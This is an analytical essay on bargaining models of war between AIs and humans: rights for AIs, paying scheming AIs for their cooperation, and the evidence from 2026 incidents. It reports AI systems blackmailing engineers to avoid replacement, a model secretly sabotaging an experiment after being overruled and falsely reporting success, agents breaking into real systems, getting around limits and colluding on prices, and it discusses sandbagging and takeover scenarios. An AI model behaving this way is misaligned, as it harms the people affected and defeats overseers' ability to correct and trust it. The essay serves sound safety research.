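The following table, calculated from their payoffs, shows how much suspicion the peace could survive. It ignores discounting.

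| Value of future trade to each side | Trades needed | Chance that the other side will attack, above which attacking is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | 1,667 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 3,334 | 83% |
| 50,000 | 16,667 | 98% |

If trade is worth only slightly more than attack, a very small suspicion that the other side will attack is enough to start a war, but if trade is worth ten times as much, each side should keep trading even if it thinks the other will probably attack. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be large, so they consider peace the more natural outcome. They add that granting the rights would itself show AIs that humans intended to cooperate.

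Studies of human conflict give some support to the idea that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But in all this research both sides were human, and neither could expect to replace the other's workers with machines.

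### If the AI's chance of victory grows

In the model, an attack is worth 5,000 to the AI however strong it becomes. Suppose instead that victory is worth 10,000, defeat is worth nothing, and the AI has a 50% chance of winning. An attack is then still worth 5,000, but if the chance of winning rises to 90%, it is worth 9,000. Trade at 3 per round is then worth more than an attack only if it lasts more than 3,000 rounds and the AI's discount factor is above about 0.9997.

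A stronger AI might also gain less from trade because it needs humans less. If it gained only 1 per round, it would need more than 9,000 rounds. But Salib and Goldstein think human help could become more valuable to the AI. If its gain doubled to 6 per round, slightly more than 1,500 rounds would be enough, fewer than at the start. Lasting peace therefore depends on whether the value of human work to the AI rises as quickly as the value of an attack.

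An AI that traded for twenty years before attacking could also seize the wealth that trade had created. Salib and Goldstein leave this out, because they compare the long-run gains from trade with a share of the wealth that exists today.

### When rights could backfire

Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose could make some AIs more dangerous. A moderate-power AI might keep the peace while it earned money, spend it on becoming a high-power AI, and attack once humans could no longer win. They argue that granting rights is still better in most cases, because their model predicts immediate war without them. That argument is weaker if the original game was an assurance game, since peace was then possible without rights.

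They expect the rights to make little difference at either extreme of AI power. A low-power AI remains under human control with or without the rights. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AI that humans consider for rights is already a high-power one.

To stop AIs from using their earnings to gain power, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight, and could not buy weapons or political influence. They might also have to keep records of how they used computing power and give regulators copies of themselves. An AI with property has something to lose, so courts could punish violations with fines. The size of a fine would depend on how much the violation helped the AI gain power, rather than on the harm it caused, because a dangerous step might not have harmed anyone yet.

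Giving AIs some of the rights humans have would work against this aim. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Privacy would make it harder to estimate an AI's strength, and unrestricted copying could soon let AIs far outnumber humans.

Salib and Goldstein have no firm view on whether AIs should vote. Without political rights, AIs might fear that a government would tax away everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that trading becomes pointless, because the country would lose the benefits of their business. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since a foreign company can usually take its business elsewhere and may have a government of its own to protect it.

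They argue that AIs should have these rights by the time the first one becomes moderately powerful, and preferably much earlier. Humans could take everything a weak AI produces, so letting it keep a share would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate later. Their main worry about acting early is that the rights would be hard to withdraw. They think this is manageable because people would quickly unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening attack by an AI. But if all AIs could lose their rights because one attacked, even peaceful AIs would have less reason to rely on those rights.

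### Who would trade with whom?

AXRP's *44* (2025), a podcast interview with Salib, considers whether companies could profitably build AIs that had rights. A company now owns everything its AI produces. If the AI could refuse work or demand payment, the company would earn less and might not build it, or might move to a country where AIs had no rights. A law that applied in only one country could therefore leave the most capable AIs without rights.

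The interview also covers what counts as one AI. Salib and Goldstein's model treats AIs as a single player, and they argue that millions of copies with the same goals could act as one. A court would need a more exact rule to decide, for example, whether the other copies owed damages if one copy broke a contract.

In other versions of the game, the human player is a company instead of all humanity. Suppose an AI depends on its developer for computers and maintenance. Peace is worth 4,000 to each, while attacking when the other stays peaceful is worth 1,500 to the AI and 2,000 to the company. Each then prefers peace if it expects peace from the other. Once the AI can survive without the company, such an attack might be worth 5,000 to it. If the AI also did better by fighting back than by giving in, it would attack whatever the company did, and the company would foresee this and attack too.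 An agreement that worked early on could therefore fail without either side having broken it.

Adding moves to the game can also make peace easier. In one version, a government gives an AI more computing power as it proves reliable, along with a minority of seats in the legislature, perhaps 15%. It also reserves some essential maintenance for humans. The AI makes itself too useful to remove and gains influence gradually, without attacking. If both follow these strategies, each gets a payoff of 4,800, compared with 4,000 if both leave each other alone. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, but a weak one, because neither side would lose anything by switching to its more cooperative strategy. The arrangement could fail if robots took over the maintenance, or if the AI used its seats to weaken the rules that limited it.

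### Paying an AI to cooperate

A government might take years to pass laws on AI rights, but a company could offer a deal to one of its AIs much sooner. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes how this might work with schemers, which are AIs that hide their real goals and secretly work against their developers. It focuses on early schemers, which have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future but could help humans against more dangerous AIs built later.

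The company would donate money to a foundation, and the foundation's trustees would spend it on whatever the AI wanted, provided this was legal and did not endanger humanity. The AI might choose computing time to think about its values, or a donation to a cause it cared about. In return, the AI would show how it had deceived its developers, report security flaws, and stop sabotaging safety research. Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until better tools made it possible to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

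An early scheming AI has few good alternatives to a deal with humans. Its developers will soon replace it, and its successor may not share its goals. It could secretly try to pass its goals on, but its developers failed to give it the goals they wanted, even with more resources and no need for secrecy. It might hope that a later AI would reward it for its help, but unlike humans, that AI does not exist yet and can't make any promises.

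Suppose there is a 30% chance that a later AI will take over, and an early AI could halve this risk by helping. That would raise humans' chance of staying in control from 70% to 85%, so they would gain by promising the early AI up to about 17% of all future resources. If the early AI has a 1% chance of taking everything and values resources in proportion to their amount, it should accept a promised 10% share if it thinks it has at least a 10% chance of receiving it. If it puts that chance at only 5%, it needs a 20% share, which is more than humans should offer.

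Like Forethought's cautious AI, an AI with modest wants would accept far less. One commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* calls the case for deals extremely strong because some schemers might have limited use for resources on the scale of the universe.

### Why would the AI believe the offer?

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that an AI cannot easily judge whether an offer is real, because humans control much of what it sees and remembers. An AI usually forgets a negotiation once it ends, while the humans keep what they learned. The humans could also have invented the offer to make the AI confess. According to Transformer, safety researchers often put AIs in simulated situations without telling them.

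An independent foundation would help because the AI would not have to rely on the company to pay. Redwood Research also suggests paying immediately for anything that people can check at once, which would build a record of kept promises that later AIs could learn about in training. Developers could attach a special marker only to true statements. Transformer reports a proposal for companies to label genuine offers this way and to compensate AIs that they deceive during safety tests. Honesty would make testing harder, though, because many tests work only if the AI can't tell that they are tests.

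*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers how to make human promises more believable and how to structure the payments. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* agrees that AIs' lack of trust in humans is a serious obstacle but considers it easier to overcome than earlier work suggested. It recommends deals that both sides can complete and check quickly. For example, an AI might demonstrate a hidden ability in return for immediate payment, so neither side has to rely on a promise about the distant future.

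### What could go wrong with deals

*A taxonomy of barriers* points out that humans also have reason to distrust the AI. They can check a security flaw it reports, but can't immediately check its promise not to attempt a takeover. Delaying payment for a long time could give the AI a reason to keep its word, because it would be paid only if humans stayed in control. This would not work for an AI that cared only about the near future.

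The people making the offer may lack the authority to promise what the AI wants. A technology company can offer money, but it can't commit governments or future generations to give an AI a share of the world's resources. One commenter on the taxonomy expects any government that takes AI risk seriously to object strongly to private negotiations with AIs known to be misaligned.

There may also be little time for deals. If AI improves very quickly, a system that its developers control too well to need a deal could, in one step, become so strong that even $100 billion would not satisfy it. The taxonomy also considers AIs that want very little, such as a high score on their tasks. It might be wrong to withhold something so easy to give just to get something in return, but an AI that received it unconditionally would have less reason to make a deal.

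Transformer describes how paying AIs for confessions could backfire. If a company offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme in order to have something to sell. An AI that was not scheming might also invent a confession, so Redwood Research suggests paying only AIs that were actually scheming and could provide real help. A commenter on the proposal recommends paying something for an admission and more for convincing evidence, because sceptics will not believe the admission alone.

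Confessing could also be a bad deal for the AI. Salib told Transformer that developers might modify the AI or refuse to release it, which would exclude it from any later cooperation between AIs and humans. The payment would have to make up for that loss. A deal with one copy of an AI also might not bind the other copies, which may not know about it. Redwood Research thinks developers could solve this by training the AI on documents about the deal, but this isn't certain to work.

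### Goldstein's other measures

Goldstein supports trade between humans and AIs and also proposes several other ways to make war less likely.

Better measurement of AI abilities would help both sides agree on who would win a conflict. But an AI that expects humans to shut it down if it scores highly has a reason to do badly on purpose. Humans who trusted the new tests might then underestimate it.

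A cap on AI abilities or a ban on using AI to improve AI would reduce the fear of a power shift. But an AI that had escaped human control would not obey either rule. If developers did, humans might have weaker AIs to defend them while the escaped one continued to improve.

*A territory for AIs* would give both sides a border to recognise, but it would also give AIs a place to build computers and weapons beyond the reach of inspectors. Like the Golan Heights, the territory would strengthen whoever held it, so the two sides might struggle to agree on who should have it.

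Goldstein also suggests making it harder for AIs to act together by building them in many different ways and giving them ties to existing countries. In an example he borrows from Schelling, a man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. But AIs that can't coordinate an attack may also be unable to agree on a peace settlement and make each other keep it.

*Political participation* would give AIs a peaceful way to protect their interests. They could become citizens of existing democracies or form a democratic state of their own. Goldstein bases this proposal on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. But software is easy to copy, so if each AI had a vote equal to a human's, AIs could soon outnumber human voters and take control of a country through an election. Capping their share of the vote would prevent this, but AIs that could never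 win a majority might have less reason to accept the results.

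## Whether AI systems and humans behave like the agents in the model

Contracts, borders and treaties keep the peace only between parties that can agree to them and keep their word. The bargaining model has two such parties, and each compares the possible gains and losses from fighting. In practice there will be many AI systems and billions of people, who disagree among themselves, and an AI might do serious harm without making any such comparison. Researchers have put current AI systems into simulated conflicts, and several real incidents in 2026 provide further evidence on whether AI systems behave as the model assumes.

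### Would AIs act together?

Copies of a single model are the AIs most likely to act as one, because they tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 copies that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their version of the code exactly the same name without having agreed on it. But making the same choices does not always serve the copies' common interest. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies could talk to each other, yet they all adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which lowered everyone's reward.

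Copies of an AI have sometimes worked together when nobody wanted them to. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. They left messages for each other, called themselves a swarm and used each other's discoveries. One reasoned that it should continue because the others were. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. It had also turned off some monitoring for these tests and used models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks.

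The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found something similar in July. After a human reviewer rejected one agent's contribution to a public software project, the agent posted a summary of its progress. A separate agent later found the summary and continued the work. According to Digital Trends, the institute traced 17 of 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

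The agents in these incidents were working on the same kind of task. AIs with different goals would have less reason to join forces, and might prefer human law to being ruled by one another. Suppose five AIs each expect 10% of all resources under human law. If they attacked together, they would have a 70% chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources.

- If all five have the same goal, each benefits from whatever the others win. Attacking is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the resources to them, compared with 50% in peace, so they attack.
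- If they have different goals, they may have to fight each other after defeating humans. If that second war also destroys a fifth and each is equally likely to win it, each can expect only about 9% from attacking, so they prefer human law.

An AI with a 40% chance of winning the second war could expect about 18%, so it would favour the joint attack. The other four could expect less than 7% each, and would have a reason to warn humans. But if all five could trust each other to split the winnings equally, each could expect about 11%, and human law would no longer be the better choice. So the ability to make binding promises, which might help AIs keep the peace with humans, could also help them combine against humans.

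Anthropic has some evidence that AIs with competing interests can cooperate at other people's expense. In its experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents that could talk privately agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without private communication, agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Price-fixing is easier to sustain than an alliance to take over, though, because the other sellers can punish a seller that cheats in the next round.

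### War without an AI government

Goldstein considers the objection that AIs could not threaten humanity without a government of their own. He thinks they might develop one gradually. They could begin by striking against companies that employ them, pool money to fund research that benefits AIs, and then fund police forces to protect themselves. Those forces might grow until they could resist a small state and collect taxes. Large AI-run corporations could also come to rival states.

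But Goldstein argues that war doesn't require any of this. Most wars today are civil wars, and AIs within a country could fight its human population much as one ethnic group fights another. Loosely coordinated AIs could wage a guerrilla war. Countries with weak political institutions would be especially vulnerable, and if AIs won in one of them, they could establish the first AI state. A single very capable system or a swarm of identical weaker ones could also fight. Goldstein therefore considers the parties' structure less important than their incentives.

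The comparison with guerrillas is a good answer to the claim that disunited AIs could not start a war. It is weaker evidence that the bargaining model would describe such a war well, because guerrillas without a leader have nobody who can accept terms for all of them.

### Which humans would be on the human side?

An AI might also find human allies. Suppose it has a 5% chance of winning a war alone, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources, so attacking is worth 4% of the original resources to it. A group of people who own 1% of the resources control data centres that would raise its chance of winning to 30%. The AI promises them a tenth of whatever it wins.

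If the group would be left with nothing after a defeat, helping the AI is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.4% to them, more than twice the 1% they have. The AI's expected share rises from 4% to 21.6%. The rest of humanity could keep the group loyal by giving it slightly more than another 1.4%, if they knew who its members were. The group might also doubt the AI's offer, because the AI might not need its allies once it had won. If they thought they had only a 40% chance of receiving their promised share, helping would be worth 0.96% to them, and they would do better to stay loyal.

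In tests, AIs have taken one person's side against another. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude a scenario in which the company was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Claude to stop raising the issue. Claude kept raising it and helped an employee blow the whistle.

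*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the assistant of a fictional company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. The model helped him mislead investors in one run, but disobeyed him and warned them in another. People who agreed with an AI's choice in such a case might not see shutting the AI down as a defence of humanity, and some might try to protect it.

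### The least cautious system

If several AIs can start a war independently, peace depends on the one most willing to fight. Suppose there are ten, each with a 5% chance of starting a conflict over some period. The chance that none of them does is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance of conflict is about 40%.

| Number of independent AIs | Chance of conflict if each has a 1% chance of starting one | Chance of conflict if each has a 5% chance |
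|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The 5% could come from ordinary errors of judgement. Suppose each AI really has a 30% chance of victory and would attack only if it thought its chance was above 50%. If their estimates vary randomly around the true figure with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, each has about a 5% chance of being optimistic enough to attack. The AI that starts the war has then probably overestimated its strength badly. The others might help humans defeat it, unless humans responded by trying to shut them all down.

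Copies of one model would make correlated errors. If ten copies always made the same decision, the chance of conflict would be only 5%, but all ten would attack together. Suppose a lone attacker has a 1% chance of taking over and ten attacking together have a 30% chance. Ten independent AIs would then take over about 0.5% of the time, and ten identical ones 1.5% of the time. The identical AIs are one-eighth as likely to start a conflict but three times as likely to take over.

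Anderson argues that AI companies underestimate this danger. Many copies of an AI may work on the same websites or code, and something they all encounter there could make them misbehave together, even if none had a lasting hostile goal. He recommends that companies use models from a different family to monitor AIs, because those models are less likely to fail in the same way.

Harm can also come from many identical choices that would each be harmless alone. Anthropic had agents compete for limited capacity on a shared system. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117.

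### Language models as rival leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Earlier studies had suggested that such models might be aggressive. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

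Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 two-player games, with 329 turns in total. In each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do, and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

| Model | Wins in games without a deadline | Wins in games with a deadline | Share of games in which it used nuclear weapons |
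|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

(The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.)

No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved conceding something, even when it was losing. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to its starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

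The models had little reason to settle in this game, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that rational opponents settle. Every game ended with a winner, so sharing the territory did not count as a success for both sides. In some scenarios, Payne warned the models that a leader who backed down could lose allies, or that the opportunity to act might not return. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, and described one of them as unpredictable, so a model that refused to compromise may have been playing the character it was given.

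GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is closer to what the theory predicts. Without a deadline, its most extreme action in a typical game scored 175 on a scale that ended at 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. With a deadline, the figure was 900. A side about to lose everything has little reason to avoid a desperate gamble, just as an AI that expects deletion may attack at poor odds. Payne suggests that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this. There were only 12 games with deadlines, and they also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

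The models also misjudged each other. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead at turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude had relied on how GPT-5.2 behaved before it became desperate. Developers could make the same mistake with an AI that was waiting for better odds.

Payne built accidents into the game by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model knew. Accidents occurred in 86% of games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both of those, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third.

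Incentives alone do not explain the results. In the same scenario about protecting an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using nuclear weapons, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack and ended after 16 turns. This difference is a reason to doubt Goldstein's view that the structure of the game matters more than who is playing it. But the models were acting as human leaders in a story, with nothing of their own at stake, so the study is better evidence about how they might advise a government in a crisis than about whether they would fight humans for their own goals.

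### Copies with conflicting orders

Anthropic created a more realistic conflict by telling three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, the copies had no information about each other. Only one version could be in use, so the stakes were hard to divide. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model and observed each run for four hours.

Copies of every model quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking out the others or with no resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The copies realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. In many of the successful runs, they apologised, removed the harmful code and asked a human to decide.

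Poor information led to these fights, and improving it helped to end them. Newer models were often better at finding a settlement, but even copies of the powerful Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating.

Appealing to a human also gave the copies a way to end their dispute. Each copy was trying to complete a job for someone, so once a person chose a language, the losing copies had no reason to continue. If an AI were fighting humans over who should have the final say, it could not settle the matter by asking them.

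### When a model faces replacement or loses an argument

In May 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in a fictional situation where emails suggested that a newer model would soon replace it. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's private information in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement had similar values, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*.

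An AI that cared only about what happened in the world would gain little by blackmailing someone to stop a successor with the same goals from replacing it. The model may have valued its own survival, or it may have been continuing the kind of story the emails suggested. The result shows that the prospect of replacement can lead to hostile behaviour, but it does not show that the model had worked out that hostility would benefit it.

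Another Anthropic study that year, of what it called "agentic misalignment", found that models from many developers sometimes blackmailed people or took other harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 blackmailed people up to 96% of the time, but that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the same test.

Anthropic first trained a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the values and ethical reasoning behind the good behaviour, the rate fell to 3%. The model's chances of success and the consequences of failure had not changed. In Carlsmith's terms, the training had apparently strengthened the model's inhibitions, which suggests that developers can make an AI less willing to fight without paying or threatening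 it.

But a model may also behave well because it recognises the test. In its report on Haiku 4.5, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic writes that the model often said it thought the scenarios were tests, so the company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency. A misaligned AI that was good at weighing costs and odds would also score zero if it suspected a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

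Lynch and colleagues looked for new problems in more recent models. In one scenario, an AI worked as a research assistant at a fictional version of an AI company. It had objected to an experiment, arguing that it would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project leader had overruled it. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one of these runs, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would notice and probably restart it. Instead, it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that the job had finished successfully. It admitted this when the project leader asked specific questions.

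This is one of the clearest cases of a model comparing its options by how likely they were to work. It considered open resistance, expected it to fail, and chose something else. The other 11 models each interfered in 2 to 13 runs but nearly always told the team. Of these, only Kimi K2.6 hid its actions, and it did so once. So most of these models were willing to disobey on principle but gave people the chance to reverse what they had done.

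The figures are rough, since a model that hid its interference in none of 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%. The results also do not rank the models fairly, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, partly by adjusting this one in response to what Gemini 3.1 Pro did. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini said that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion of a test made no clear difference.

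### Harm without a decision to fight

Some of these doubts do not apply to real incidents, because these affected people outside the test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had told the models they were doing a hacking exercise in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet.

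Anthropic found no sign in these cases that the models were coordinating, evading oversight or pursuing goals beyond the exercise. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5, for example, kept insisting that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clearer evidence that it was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

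A similar bias could cause a war between an AI and humans. In the usual account of information failure, rational opponents disagree because each has private information. But Mythos 5 had the relevant evidence and interpreted it in whatever way let it continue. An AI that reasoned like this about its chances of victory could be overconfident even if humans told it everything they knew, so sharing information might not prevent a conflict.

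The incidents also bear on the objection that an AI may be more like a hurricane than an opponent people can negotiate with. Another model, Opus 4.7, realised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed this. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its targets were real, but it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays. Present AIs respond to reasons, but not reliably enough for people to depend on it in a dispute.

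In October, Anthropic disclosed a further set of unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company attributed most of them to Claude working around obstacles instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as instructed. One model hit an error in a university's online analysis tool and exploited a security flaw to finish its calculations. Another submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it.

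In July, Haiku 4.5 had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages and seems to have made up sample text without intending to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until late September, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's report described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration nevertheless responded by requiring AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents.

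None of these actions makes sense as a move in a conflict. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a group that tests AI models, concludes that surviving a determined shutdown effort appears well beyond the abilities AI agents have shown. According to the weak-AI claim, systems with so little chance of victory should avoid provoking humans. These systems provoked humans anyway because they were focused on a task and gave too little weight to the harm. Threats and offers of payment would probably not have stopped them, since both work only on an agent that considers the consequences.

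Better training might make AI systems less likely to work around restrictions. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or repairing training exercises that rewarded models for doing so. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access in its internal tests until it can show that its safeguards are reliable.

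An unplanned incident could still lead to a deliberate war if humans mistook it for an attack. Suppose that one AI in 100 is hostile and the rest are careless, and that a hostile AI has a 50% chance of breaking into a government system while a careless one has a 5% chance. After a break-in, there is only about a 9% chance that the AI responsible is hostile. But a government should treat it as hostile if ignoring a real attack would be more than about ten times as bad as shutting down a careless AI by mistake.

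With present systems, shutting the AI down is usually the right decision, because a mistaken shutdown does little damage and the AI cannot effectively fight back. A moderate-power AI might resist, and other AIs might conclude that they were next. A mistaken shutdown could then start the war that the government was trying to prevent. Like the players in Payne's game, the government would see what the AI had done without knowing whether it was intentional.
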